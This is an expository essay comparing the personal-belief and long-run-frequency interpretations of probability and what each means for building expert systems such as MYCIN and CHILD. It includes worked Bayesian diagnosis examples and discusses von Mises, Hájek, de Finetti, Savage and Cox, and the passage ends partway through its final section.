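# Probability as Personal Belief or Long-Run Frequency, and What the Choice Means for Expert Systems

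## What a probability is used for in an expert system

An expert system is a computer program that stores specialists' knowledge of a narrow field and uses it to give advice about particular cases. Researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, in fields such as chemistry, medicine and mineral exploration. Specialist knowledge is rarely certain, so builders often attach numbers to the facts and rules, and many have used probabilities. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses the chance that a statement is true or that an event occurs. People mostly agree on how to calculate with probabilities but much less on what they mean. Some take a probability to measure how strongly one person believes something, and others take it to be the share of cases in which something happens over the long run. A builder who has to put several hundred probabilities into a program needs to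 know which meaning applies.

A group at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a typical expert system, in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections. In *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) divide such a program into a knowledge base, which holds the facts and associations of the subject, and an inference engine, which draws conclusions from them. A user types in a description of a new case and gets back advice with an explanation. Engineers help experts build the system, and the people who later use it are normally not those experts.

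Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* prints part of a consultation about a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. The physician enters the patient's age and sex, the source of the sample and what the laboratory saw under the microscope. After about fifty questions, the program prints four possible organisms and recommends one drug that covers all of them. It uses about 500 if-then rules. One of them, put roughly in English, is that if the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold a certain laboratory dye), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that it is bacteroides.

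The 0.6 is a certainty factor, MYCIN's own measure, not a probability, but it is there for the same reason a probability would be. Buchanan and Shortliffe recall in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* (1984) that the physicians who supplied the rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". All but about 60 of the rules ended up with a number.

The builders could hardly have avoided probabilities by writing the exceptions into the rules. A toothache usually means a cavity, but it may mean gum disease, an abscess, or any of an open-ended list of other problems. Not all the exceptions are known, and a dentist often cannot tell which of the known ones applies to a patient. Leaving the exceptions out is not safe either, as Pearl (2009) shows in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* with two harmless statements: the roof next door gets wet whenever this one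 does, and hosing this roof makes it wet. By strict logic, it follows, wrongly, that hosing this roof wets the one next door. With a probability, the builder can record that the first statement usually holds without listing the exceptions.

Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991), in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, distinguish three tasks of a diagnostic program: inferring the likely cause of a problem, choosing which further test is worth its cost, and choosing a treatment. A 15% chance of a serious disease may be too low to justify an operation but high enough to justify another test.

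### The rules of probability

The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published the standard rules in 1933. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives them in a form close to this one, where P(A) stands for the probability of A:

- P(A) ≥ 0. No probability is negative.
- P(A) = 1 if A is certain.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

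So the probabilities of a statement and its denial add up to 1. If 1% of people have a disease, 99% do not.

A conditional probability, P(A | B), is the probability of A given B. To find it, divide the probability that both are true by the probability of B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) > 0

A fair die lands on 1 with probability 1/6 and on an odd number with probability 1/2, so the probability of a 1 given an odd number is 1/3.

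Multiplying out gives P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B). The same reasoning with the letters exchanged gives P(A and B) = P(B | A) × P(A). The two right-hand sides must be equal, and with H for a hypothesis and E for a piece of evidence this yields Bayes's theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(H | E) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. The evidence can turn up whether or not the hypothesis is true, so P(E) is a sum over both possibilities:

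P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)

There is a shorter version for people who think in odds. The odds on H are P(H) / P(not H), and the likelihood ratio is P(E | H) / P(E | not H), that is, how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Then:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Bayes' theorem is useful to a builder because it gives the probability of a cause given the evidence from the probability of the evidence given each cause. In Pearl's example, someone at the next table in a casino calls out "twelve", and a listener wants to know whether that person is rolling two dice or spinning a roulette wheel. The probability of a twelve is 1/36 with the dice and 1/38 with the wheel, and a count of the tables in the room supplies the prior. Judging the probability of dice given a twelve directly would require long training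 in that casino. Similarly, in medicine, how often a disease produces a symptom is fairly stable, but the probability of the disease given the symptom changes, as Henrion and colleagues point out, with how common the other explanations are. It is therefore often better to store the first probability and compute the second.

These rules don't determine the starting probabilities, except that what is certain gets 1 and what is impossible gets 0. The different interpretations of probability also don't quite share one mathematics, although people often say they do. Humphreys (1998), in *Probability, interpretations of*, holds that this claim fails on close examination and that each interpretation needs a calculus suited to its subject matter. Some of the trouble comes from infinite collections of events, which a program with a finite list of diseases and findings can do without. In such a program,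 both proportions of cases and consistent degrees of belief obey the three rules above.

### One diagnosis, worked twice

Suppose that 1% of the people who come for a test have a certain disease. The test detects 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy. A patient tests positive. What is the probability that the patient has the disease?

The prior is 0.01. The sick contribute 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009 to the probability of a positive result, and the healthy contribute 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495. So:

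P(disease | positive) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495) = 0.154, or about 15%

In odds, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 and the prior odds are 1 to 99. The posterior odds are therefore 18 to 99, which is the same 15%.

The calculation can also start from people. Take 10,000 patients in whom these rates hold exactly:

| | Sick | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90 | 495 | 585 |
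| Test negative | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 people who test positive, 90 are sick, which is again about 15%. The share is low even though the test is decent, because the healthy outnumber the sick by 99 to 1, and even a small error rate among the healthy produces more false positives than there are true positives.

Many doctors get this wrong. Gigerenzer (2011) gave 160 gynaecologists a similar problem about breast cancer, with a false-positive rate of 9%. The right answer was about 9%, but 60% of the gynaecologists chose 80% to 90%, and another 19% chose 1%. Stating the problem in counts of people helps. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, show that the count and probability versions are mathematically equivalent, but that the counts need fewer steps. When they gave statistically untrained people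 the counts, up to half of the answers came from correct Bayesian reasoning. This finding is about presentation and doesn't favour reading probabilities as frequencies, since a person who regards a probability as an opinion can still picture 10,000 imaginary patients to get the sum right.

The prior matters as much as the test. If 10% of the people who came were sick, the same positive result would give 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or 67%. Further evidence works in the same way, with the old posterior as the new prior. A second positive result would raise 15% to about 77%, assuming the two tests' errors are unrelated among sick patients and among healthy ones. Some early diagnostic programs relied on this assumption to multiply together the probabilities of many findings. One program for acute abdominal pain averaged over 90% correct diagnoses, compared with 65% to 80% for experienced physicians,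 according to Henrion and colleagues.

The error rates in the example above match an expert's estimates for a real medical problem. *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues, 1993) describes CHILD, a demonstration system for newborn babies with heart disease at the Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. Doctors there must make a first diagnosis from what another hospital tells them over the telephone, which may include a report that the baby's electrocardiogram shows a thickened left heart chamber. The expert judged that such reports detect the thickening in 90% of babies who have it and wrongly report it in 5% of babies without it.

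The thickening is itself only a sign of disease. The expert estimated its probability at 90% in babies with one particular defect, a blockage between the heart and the lungs, and at 10% or less in the other five conditions. A positive report therefore has a probability of about 0.815 with the blockage (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) and at most 0.135 without it, a likelihood ratio of roughly 6. This is much lower than the ratio of 18 for the thickening itself, but the report still raises the probability of the blockage to 64%, because the prior was 22% and not 1%. Two more findings, from an X-ray and a measurement of blood oxygen, raise it to 76%.

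### A fact about patients, or a belief about one

Both calculations gave 15%, so the arithmetic does not determine whether that number is a fact about a population or a belief about this patient.

Henrion and colleagues define the alternatives briefly. A subjective probability, or personal probability, expresses a person's degree of belief in a statement or event, given that person's current information. On the frequency view, a probability is a property of a population of similar events, such as the fraction of heads in a long sequence of coin tosses. (They also mention propensity, a physical tendency of a device such as a coin, which like frequency exists outside any observer.)

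If the 15% is a frequency, it means that 15 in every 100 people who test positive in this population have the disease. This is true regardless of what anyone believes, and strictly it describes the population rather than the individual patient, who either has the disease or does not. If the 15% is a personal probability, it is how strongly a physician who knows the three rates, the test result and nothing else relevant should believe that this patient is sick. A colleague who also knows that the patient's mother had the disease may reasonably hold a higher probability, and neither is mistaken. People who take the personal view therefore speak of "your" probability or "expert A's" rather than "the" probability.

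Whether the builder of an expert system treats probability as personal belief or long-run frequency determines what can have a probability, who supplies it and how anyone can check it.

Every input in the worked example has an obvious population behind it, but often there is none. Henrion and colleagues (1991) give the example of room-temperature superconductivity being discovered before the year 2000. Someone who holds the personal view will assign this a probability, but a frequentist will not, because the event belongs to no obvious repeatable sequence. Henrion and colleagues add that almost all real problems of interest to system builders involve at least some quantities for which data do not exist or cost too much to collect. A strict frequentist would have to leave those entries blank or find some population to which the case belongs.

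If probabilities are frequencies, they should come from records, and an expert's estimates only substitute for records that nobody has, whereas if they are beliefs, the expert is the proper source. CHILD needed 230 numbers, which began as one expert's judgements. But the doctor at the telephone wants to know what is wrong with the baby, not a colleague's opinion in numerical form. Lauritzen (2011), in *Expert Systems and Local Computation*, says that classical expert systems model the expert, while probabilistic ones model the domain. Spiegelhalter and colleagues combine the two readings by treating the expert's figures as beliefs about unknown frequencies, to be revised as real cases come in.

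The two kinds of probability are also checked differently. Builders can test a frequency of 15% by following up a few hundred people with positive results and counting the sick. A personal probability of 15% for one patient is harder to test, because a single outcome does not refute it. Builders can check whether it fits with the same person's other probabilities, or whether about 15% of the many patients to whom that person gives 15% turn out to be sick. With enough data, the two interpretations tend to give similar numbers, because someone who updates by Bayes's theorem will generally end up close to the observed frequency. But builders consult experts mostly where data are scarce, and the checks may then have to rely on judgement too. For example, before comparing CHILD with any babies' records, its builders ran typical textbook cases through it and changed 13 of its 114 probability distributions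 to make it behave reasonably.

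## Probability as long-run frequency

Frequentists interpret probabilities as frequencies, and try to keep judgement out by assigning them only to things that happen repeatedly. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics* (1941), the applied mathematician Richard von Mises argues that probability theory describes mass phenomena, such as games of chance or the occurrence of a trait in a large population, much as the theory of electricity describes electrical phenomena. He refuses to apply it to whether Napoleon was a real person or a myth, because that is an isolated fact and belongs to no series of observations. In his view, the everyday use of "probably" for such questions is no objection to his definition, just as everyday uses of "energy" are no objection to the physicists' definition.

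### Shares and limits

In the simplest version of the view, which philosophers call finite frequentism, a probability is a proportion of an actual group. If the table in the previous section described real patients, the probability of disease given a positive result would be 90/585. The Victorian logician John Venn, discussing the proportion of boys and girls among births, wrote that probability "is nothing but that proportion". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many scientists and statisticians tacitly assume the same.

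But the observed share varies from group to group. The next 585 patients who test positive might include 80 sick people, or 100. Venn, and later von Mises and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, therefore used the value the share would settle on if the series never ended. If a coin lands heads, tails, heads, heads, heads, tails, the share of heads after each toss is 1/1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 4/6. The share has a limit of 1/2 if, for any margin, however small, there is a point in the series after which it always stays within that margin of 1/2.

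Reichenbach, in *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, writes the definition for two classes of events. A is the reference class, here the people who test positive, and B is the feature of interest, here having the disease:

P(B | A) = the limit, as n grows, of (number of cases of both A and B among the first n) / (number of cases of A among the first n)

On the frequency view, disease has a probability only within some class of people. Reichenbach also treats it as an empirical question whether two given classes have a probability at all, since the share of one class that belongs to the other might never settle, however many cases are counted.

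### Von Mises's two conditions

Von Mises asks for more than a limit. He calls a series that qualifies a collective, and his maxim was "first the collective, then the probability", which Yap (2022) still recommends to teachers of statistics. A collective is an endless series of results that meets two conditions:

- The share of each possible result has a limit.
- The limit stays the same in any endless part of the series that someone picks out by a rule using only the position of a result and the results before it.

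The second condition rules out successful betting systems. In the endless series heads, tails, heads, tails, and so on, the share of heads has a limit of 1/2, but a gambler who bets on heads at every odd-numbered toss always wins. In a collective, no such rule helps, whether the gambler waits for three tails in a row or bets only on prime-numbered tosses. Von Mises based this condition on experience. Gamblers have tried many systems on real games of chance, and the shares of wins and losses have stayed about the same.

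The second condition also implies that, in a collective where the probability of a win is p, the probability of two wins in a row is p × p. This rule fails in the alternating series, where half the tosses are heads but two heads never come together. Under the rule, a player who wins 60% of single games wins a set of three games (by taking at least two) with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. For von Mises, every problem in probability consists of using the known shares in some series to work out the shares in another series built from them. The diagnosis in the previous section fits this description, since it uses three known rates to calculate a fourth.

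Reichenbach did without the second condition and accepted a probability of 1/2 for heads in the alternating series. The condition is hard to state precisely. If any selection counted as a rule, one could pick out just the heads. Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, recounts how mathematicians tried to fix the list of permitted rules. Abraham Wald proved in 1938 that collectives exist for any list whose rules can be numbered first, second, third and so on. But a year later Jean Ville showed that every such list permits some series for a fair coin in which the share of heads eventually approaches 1/2 only from above. Someone who always bets on heads in that series is sure to be ahead at some point. Ville's result is a serious problem for von Mises's account of randomness, but it does not affect the limit itself.

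A propensity is a physical tendency of the coin or die itself, not of the series of results. The American philosopher Charles Peirce wrote in 1910 that a die has a "would-be", much like a person's habit, and Karl Popper developed the idea in the 1950s. A die that nobody ever throws has a propensity but no actual frequency. An expert-system builder who prefers propensities will still usually have to estimate them by counting results.

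### What a builder gains

A frequency is calculated from recorded cases, so an auditor who doubts a program's figure of 15% can recount the patients it came from instead of following up new ones. Two auditors who count the same records by the same definitions will get the same answer, whatever their opinions about the disease, while two experts asked to estimate the probability may not.

The records also supply a margin of error. For a share based on n cases, where n is large, a common formula for a 90% interval is:

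share ± 1.645 × √(share × (1 − share) / n)

If 90 of 585 people are sick, the 90% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 13% to 18%. If 3 of 20 are sick, almost the same share, the interval is 2% to 28%. As von Mises explains, someone who computes such an interval each time new data arrive, and each time says that the true value lies inside it, will be right in 90% of cases, whatever the prior. The 90% is therefore the frequency of correct statements over many intervals, not the probability that this particular interval contains the true value.

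All this assumes that the records behave like part of a collective, and they may not. In *Probability, Statistics and Truth*, von Mises reports that figures on the sex of newborn babies fit the theory very well, but that statistics of deaths and suicides first had to be reduced to collectives. A builder can use his second condition to check the records by comparing the earlier half with the later half, or by looking only at the patients who came directly after a sick one. If the share differs greatly between the halves or among those patients, the records mix several populations or an epidemic is under way, and the margin of error is misleading.

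The frequency view allows the use of Bayes's theorem. Von Mises derives it as an ordinary result about collectives, says that it settles the question completely when the prior is known, and calls some statisticians' hostility to it "completely unfounded". In medical diagnosis, a survey of patients can supply both the prior and the rates of each symptom. The early Bayesian diagnosis programs of the 1960s, such as Homer Warner's and Anthony Gorry and Octo Barnett's, took their numbers from such surveys.

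### Hájek's objections and the replies

The philosopher Alan Hájek published fifteen arguments against finite frequentism in 1997 and another fifteen against the limiting version in 2009. He also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, which contains many of these arguments.

He objects that, under the finite version, a coin tossed exactly once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. A coin that nobody tosses has no probability of heads, although a coin that nobody measures still has a diameter. Any coin tossed an odd number of times is biased by definition. A fair coin may well land heads nine times in ten, but if the probability simply is the share of heads, we can't call that result misleading. The definition also produces unwanted probabilities. Hájek belongs to a group that also contains the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle in Santa Monica and Mount Everest. Half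 of its members are under seven feet tall, but it would be odd to say that his probability of being under seven feet is therefore one half.

Hájek sums up his view as "good methodology, bad analysis", which a builder could accept. Counting patients remains a good way to estimate a probability even if the count is not what "probability" means. But the builder then needs another account of what the count estimates.

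Hájek objects that defining probability as a limiting frequency makes it depend on tosses that never happen, of a coin that would have to last forever, and that there may be no fact about how those tosses would turn out. The limit also depends on the order of the tosses. The share of even numbers tends to 1/2 when the whole numbers are listed as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, but to 1/4 when they are listed as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on, with an even number in every fourth place. In a finite group of patients, the share who are sick is the same whatever order they are counted in.

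For a builder, the more serious trouble is that a limit says nothing about any finite stretch. Suppose that the limit is 15% and that 60% of the first thousand patients are sick. There is no contradiction, because the rest of the endless series can bring the share down again. The same is true of the first million. Strictly, then, no record could ever refute a claim about a limit, and the auditor's advantage is gone. (Limits also break the version of the addition rule that covers infinitely many events. In the series 1, 2, 3 and so on, each number has a limiting share of 0, yet together they make up the whole series. This does no harm in a program with a finite list of diseases.)

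Even philosophers sympathetic to the frequency definition have given it up. Bas van Fraassen, in *Relative Frequencies*, says Reichenbach's version "cannot be true", though he agrees with Reichenbach that the statistical theories of physics are only about actual frequencies.

Von Mises answered the objection that all real series are finite by comparing them to straight lines. Real lines are finite too, but geometry still uses infinite ones and could not define parallels without them. Steeger develops a similar idea more carefully. As a sphere grows, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches zero. No infinite sphere exists, but zero is still a good approximation of the ratio for very large spheres. Steeger proposes that a probability is likewise a limiting value that describes an actual proportion to within a stated tolerance, so nobody has to believe in an endless series.

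On this account, a probability of 1/2 for heads is correct if a tolerance of 0.05 is good enough. Persi Diaconis and colleagues found that a tossed coin lands on the side it started from about 51% of the time. Steeger says that with a tolerance below 0.01 and a quarter of a million tosses, one would have to record which side was up at the start and use a probability other than 1/2.

This seems a good answer for anyone with plenty of records, since the number can again be checked against the data. Steeger admits that someone has to choose the tolerance, so the number is no longer wholly independent of people, and that the account leaves out the explanation of randomness that von Mises attempted. The account also covers only roughly stable frequencies, and Steeger does not offer it for statements about how confident one person is of rain tomorrow.

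### Small samples

Peter Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) uses the case of a single trial to challenge the frequency definition. If a treatment has been tried once and worked, the ratio of successes to trials is 1, and a program that uses this ratio as the probability will treat success next time as certain. With no trials, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

The usual reply is that, by the law of large numbers, the share is very likely to be close to the probability over many independent trials. Critics may ask what "very likely" means, since the law seems to explain one probability by another. Von Mises reads the law as a statement about how the results are arranged in a series. In a long series of fair coin tosses cut into blocks of 1,000, more than 99% of the blocks will contain between 45% and 55% heads. With blocks of ten, only about a quarter will, because only five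 heads falls within that range.

The law therefore helps with the large blocks but does very little for the small ones. Frequentists can compute an interval for a sample of any size, so Cheeseman goes a little too far when he concludes that the reply excludes small samples from probability altogether. The formula given earlier breaks down for one success in one trial, where it produces a margin of zero, but a standard exact method gives a 90% interval of 5% to 100%. That interval is valid but rules out almost nothing. Von Mises accepted that such intervals "cannot be very substantial" when the data are weak. An expert system that has to compare two treatments needs a narrower interval, and for many of its entries a builder has only a handful of cases.

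### A million combinations of findings

Even large hospitals have small samples of similar patients, because patients differ in so many ways. Suppose a program asks 20 yes-or-no questions about each patient. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of answers. A hospital with 10,000 patients on record will have seen fewer than 1% of these combinations, and many of those only once. If the next patient has a new combination, the share of earlier patients like this one who had the disease is again 0/0. If there was one such patient before, the share is 0 or 1. With 30 questions, there would be more than a billion combinations.

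By the 1980s many AI researchers had concluded that probabilistic programs need vast amounts of data, which was one reason for inventing other ways to handle uncertainty. Cheeseman calls this belief a fallacy and traces it to the frequency definition. Under that definition, the probability of an infection given a patient's symptoms is the share of earlier patients with exactly those symptoms who were infected, which in practice nobody can compute. In his view, every method lacks the same information, whatever its numbers are called, and has to make up for it with assumptions.

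The most common assumption is that, among patients with the same disease, having one finding doesn't change the probability of having another. This assumption let early diagnostic programs multiply probabilities together. For 20 findings, a builder then needs only 20 numbers per disease, each the share of patients with that disease who have a given finding. A few hundred patients are enough to estimate these shares reasonably well.

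A frequentist can make this assumption too, so Cheeseman's explanation is not quite complete. Frequentists need vast records only if they also refuse to assume anything about combinations that nobody has seen. For a frequentist, though, the assumption is a factual claim about patients, and it may well be false, because people with the same infection who have a high fever are also more likely to have a fast pulse. With 20 findings there are 190 pairs to check, which is feasible, but the records will run out long before anyone has checked the larger groups. Cheeseman instead justifies the assumption as the only consistent one for someone who knows nothing about how the findings interact. If new cases then differ clearly from the program's predictions, he concludes that information is missing and wants the builder to add it.

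## Probability as personal degree of belief

On the personal view, a probability is the strength of someone's belief. A doctor can have such a belief about what is wrong with a patient even when no hospital's records contain the same combination of findings. The logician Augustus De Morgan wrote in 1847 that by degree of probability "we really mean, or ought to mean, degree of belief" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But he did not make clear how to put a number on a belief, or why such numbers should obey the rules of probability. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey answered both questions in a 1926 essay, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti did so independently a few years later. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage rebuilt the theory on people's choices in general instead of on bets.

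### Belief as a price

A person's degree of belief in a statement is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 euro if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Someone who would trade at 30 cents in either direction believes the statement to degree 0.3. De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, calls this price a betting ratio. Someone who sets it at 0.30 must be equally ready to pay 3, 30 or 300 lire for a promise of 10, 100 or 1,000 lire if the statement is true, and to make the same promise for the same payment. The same price must apply to buying and selling because otherwise the person could name a low price to buy or a high price to sell.

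Suppose a physician gives 0.6 to the statement that a patient has an infection, and also 0.6 to its denial. The physician will then pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if the patient has an infection, and 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if the patient does not. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the physician spends 1.20, gets back 1, and loses 0.20 either way. If both prices were 0.40, an opponent could buy the two tickets from the physician for 0.80 and collect 1. The physician avoids a certain loss only if the two prices add up to 1. Philosophers call a set of bets that loses for certain a Dutch book.

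De Finetti gives a similar example using the three possible results of a match. If someone's prices for a win, a draw and a loss are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40, an opponent can sell that person three tickets, each paying 100 lire if its result occurs, and so take in 110 lire and pay out 100. The addition rule follows in the same way. When A and B cannot both be true, a ticket on "A or B" pays exactly what separate tickets on A and on B pay together. Someone who prices the single ticket differently from the pair has set two prices for the same thing, and an opponent can buy at the lower price and sell at the higher.

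For a diagnostic program, conditional probabilities matter more. Their price is that of a ticket with a refund: a ticket on the disease, say, whose buyer gets the money back if the test is negative. In the diagnosis worked earlier, 1% of people were sick and 5.85% tested positive, 0.9% being both. Suppose that a physician accepts these figures but thinks that a positive result means an 80% chance of disease, as most of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists did in a similar problem. This physician will pay 0.80 for the refundable ticket. An opponent can put together the same payments from two other tickets:

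- one that pays 1 if the patient tests positive and is sick, at a price of 0.009
- one that pays 0.80 if the patient tests negative, at a price of 0.80 × 0.9415, or about 0.753

The pair costs 0.762 at the physician's own prices. The opponent buys the pair from the physician and sells the physician the refundable ticket, so the physician loses almost 4 cents whatever happens. The pair and the refundable ticket cost the same only if the refundable ticket is priced at 0.009 / 0.0585, the 15% that Bayes's theorem gave.

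A set of prices is coherent if no combination of bets at those prices loses for certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument is incomplete without its converse, which is that prices that obey the rules of probability are coherent. Without the converse, even people who follow the rules might be open to a sure loss. John Kemeny proved it in 1955. If the list of possibilities is finite and the prices obey the rules, the average gain from any combination of bets, weighted by the person's own probabilities, is zero. The average would be negative if every outcome brought a loss, so a sure loss is impossible.

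Coherence applies to beliefs held at one time. The price the physician puts on the refundable ticket reflects what the physician believes now about a patient who may test positive. Under a separate rule, conditioning, the physician adopts that price as the new probability once the test comes back positive. Followers of de Finetti accept both rules, and a program that updates by Bayes's theorem follows both.

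### Declining to bet

The American philosopher Henry Kyburg, who published a long criticism of the personal view in 1978, observed that anyone can see 1.20 is a bad price for a certain return of 1 and turn the offer down, whatever they believe about the infection. If so, the sure loss gives people a reason to be careful with bets but no reason to make their beliefs follow the rules of probability.

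Even willing bettors may not reveal what they believe. They may misstate the price they consider fair in order to exploit an opponent. A dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, and if the stakes are kept small to avoid this problem, people may not bother to think about the bet. The bet can also affect the event, as when someone stakes so much on sleeping well that they lie awake. Some bets could not be collected even if won. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man in Britain placed a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended.

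The usual reply is that a degree of belief can be the price a person considers fair to both sides, whether or not anyone bets. The two tickets on the infection are together worth exactly 1 euro, so a person who considers 1.20 euros a fair price for the pair has made a mistake even if no bookmaker exploits it. Ramsey also found the fault in the valuation itself. He thought it absurd that someone with such beliefs would choose differently depending on how the same options were described.

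This reply works well enough for people who decline to bet, but not for people who have no single fair price. A physician might be willing to buy a ticket at 0.20 or sell it at 0.40, but do neither at prices in between, and it would be hard to call that inconsistent. The standard personal view assumes that everyone has one price for every statement, and several rival methods for expert systems began by dropping that assumption.

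Kyburg also objected that real people don't know all the logical consequences of what they believe. Coherence requires a price of 1 for every logical truth, including those nobody has worked out. Savage admitted that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to calculate the digit to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

Henrion and colleagues answer that the theory is a standard for reasoning, not a description of it. Decision analysts want to improve on unaided judgement, and people's inconsistencies are a reason to give them help, much as our weakness at mental arithmetic is a reason to use calculators. Still, a standard that nobody can meet is of little use without a way to get closer to it. Builders of expert systems can get closer by asking only for numbers that cannot conflict. Any three numbers from 0 to 1 can serve as the prior, the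 detection rate and the false-positive rate of a test, and the program calculates everything else. The physician's numbers in the example conflicted only because they included a fourth, the 80%. In large programs the exact calculation can take too long, and a program that uses shortcuts may give slightly incoherent answers.

### Savage's argument from choices

Ramsey considered the betting method sound but limited, and based his own theory on choices of every kind, since any decision under uncertainty is in a sense a bet. He began with an event that a person doesn't care about in itself, such as the toss of a coin. If the person is equally happy to get a holiday on heads and a book on tails, or the other way round, heads has a probability of 1/2 for that person. Such a coin can then serve to measure how much the person values different things. Once those values are known, so are the probabilities.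 If someone is indifferent between something worth 70 for certain and a gamble worth 100 if X is true and 20 if not, then:

P(X) = (70 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.625

Three years later, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey dropped the psychological reading of these numbers and took them to express a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

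Savage's argument also starts from preferences. He assumes that a person can rank all the available options without cycles, and that circumstances in which two options have the same result make no difference to the choice between them. Suppose that a physician would rather have a prize depend on the patient having disease A than on the patient having disease B. Savage defines A as more probable than B for this physician. Now suppose that both options also pay the prize if the patient has a third disease, C, which cannot occur together with A or B. Both options change in the same way, so the preference must stay the same. "A or C" is therefore more probable than "B or C" for the physician, which is a non-numerical form of the addition rule.

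Comparing bets on the disease with bets on a chance process, such as coin tosses, gives a numerical probability. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 sequences of heads and tails. Suppose the physician has no preference among the sequences and would rather stake the prize on the disease than on 157 of them, but would rather stake it on 158 of them than on the disease. The physician's probability of the disease then lies between 157/1,024 and 158/1,024, or between 15.3% and 15.4%. More tosses would narrow the range. Savage proved that a person whose preferences meet all his conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility with a unique set of probabilities.

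The philosopher Lyle Zynda and others have criticized the words "as if", arguing that numbers that are not probabilities can represent the same preferences. For instance, one could multiply each probability by 9 and add 1, so that an impossible event scores 1 and a certain event scores 10, and then adjust the formula for expected utility to match. This matters less to someone building an expert system than to a philosopher, because each score corresponds to one probability, and a program that used the scores with the adjusted formula would give the same advice.

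Another criticism is that belief should not depend on desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary monk who has no preferences but still forms beliefs. Many diagnostic programs resemble the monk, since they list likely diseases and leave the decisions to someone else.

### Cox's argument from plausibility

In 1946 the American physicist Richard Cox gave an argument that involves neither bets nor preferences. He asked what any numerical measure of plausibility must be like if it is to be consistent. Artificial intelligence researchers mostly overlooked the result until the 1980s, when Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz, in *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning*, restated it for them as seven conditions. Three of these are that every statement must be clear enough for an all-knowing being to say whether it is true, that every such statement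 can have a degree of belief, and that this degree can depend on what else the believer knows. The others are:

- A single real number expresses a degree of belief.
- The belief in "Q and R" depends only on the belief in Q and the belief in R supposing that Q is true.
- The belief in "not Q" depends only on the belief in Q, and falls as that belief rises.
- Logically equivalent statements get the same belief.

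Let F be the function that combines two beliefs into a belief in "Q and R". For three statements Q, R and S, one can combine Q and R first and then add S, or combine R and S first and then add Q. The result is the same statement, so it must have the same belief:

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

Here x is the belief in Q, y the belief in R given Q, and z the belief in S given both. Cox showed that, if F is smooth enough and increases with each input, every solution to this equation becomes multiplication after a suitable change of scale. This gives F(x, y) = x × y, which is the multiplication rule of probability. The condition on "not Q" similarly leads to the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its denial add up to 1. Any measure that meets the conditions is therefore either probability or a rescaled version of it, such as odds.

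Horvitz and colleagues use these conditions to identify where other methods depart from probability. In one kind of fuzzy logic, which some expert systems used, the belief in "Q and R" is the smaller of the beliefs in Q and in R. For a fair coin, this rule assigns a belief of 0.5 to heads, 0.5 to tails, and 0.5 to both on the same toss. The rule breaks the second condition in the list above because it ignores how R depends on Q.

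Cheeseman concludes from Cox's result that any method that expresses plausibility as one real number either is equivalent to probability or violates a basic requirement. Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, makes the stronger claim, posed as a challenge, that probability can do better anything the alternative methods can do. Cox's argument supports Cheeseman's claim more than Lindley's, because it does not refute the view that one number is not enough.

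Cheeseman's claim also needs a correction. Cox's proof treats the equation for F as holding for all values of x, y and z, but a program with a finite list of statements has only finitely many beliefs, so most combinations of values never come up. In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern constructed a finite example that meets conditions like Cox's but cannot be rescaled into a probability. The mathematician Jeff Paris had already published a version of the theorem that avoids the problem by adding a condition, roughly that there are enough statements for their degrees of belief to come as close as one likes to any combination of values.

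No finite list of diseases and findings meets that condition by itself. One way to meet it is to let the program also hold beliefs about an endless series of coin tosses unrelated to the patient, much as Savage's argument does. Halpern considered the assumptions needed to restore the theorem rather strong. A builder could reject them, but would then rely on a measure of belief that might fail once someone added enough coin tosses to the list.

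### Whose probability a program gives

On the personal view, P(X) is incomplete because it leaves out what the assessor knows. Henrion and colleagues write P(X | s), where s is all of that knowledge, and P(X | E, s) after new evidence E arrives. X can be a one-off event, such as the discovery of room-temperature superconductivity before 2000, because a person can still put a price on a ticket that pays out if it happens.

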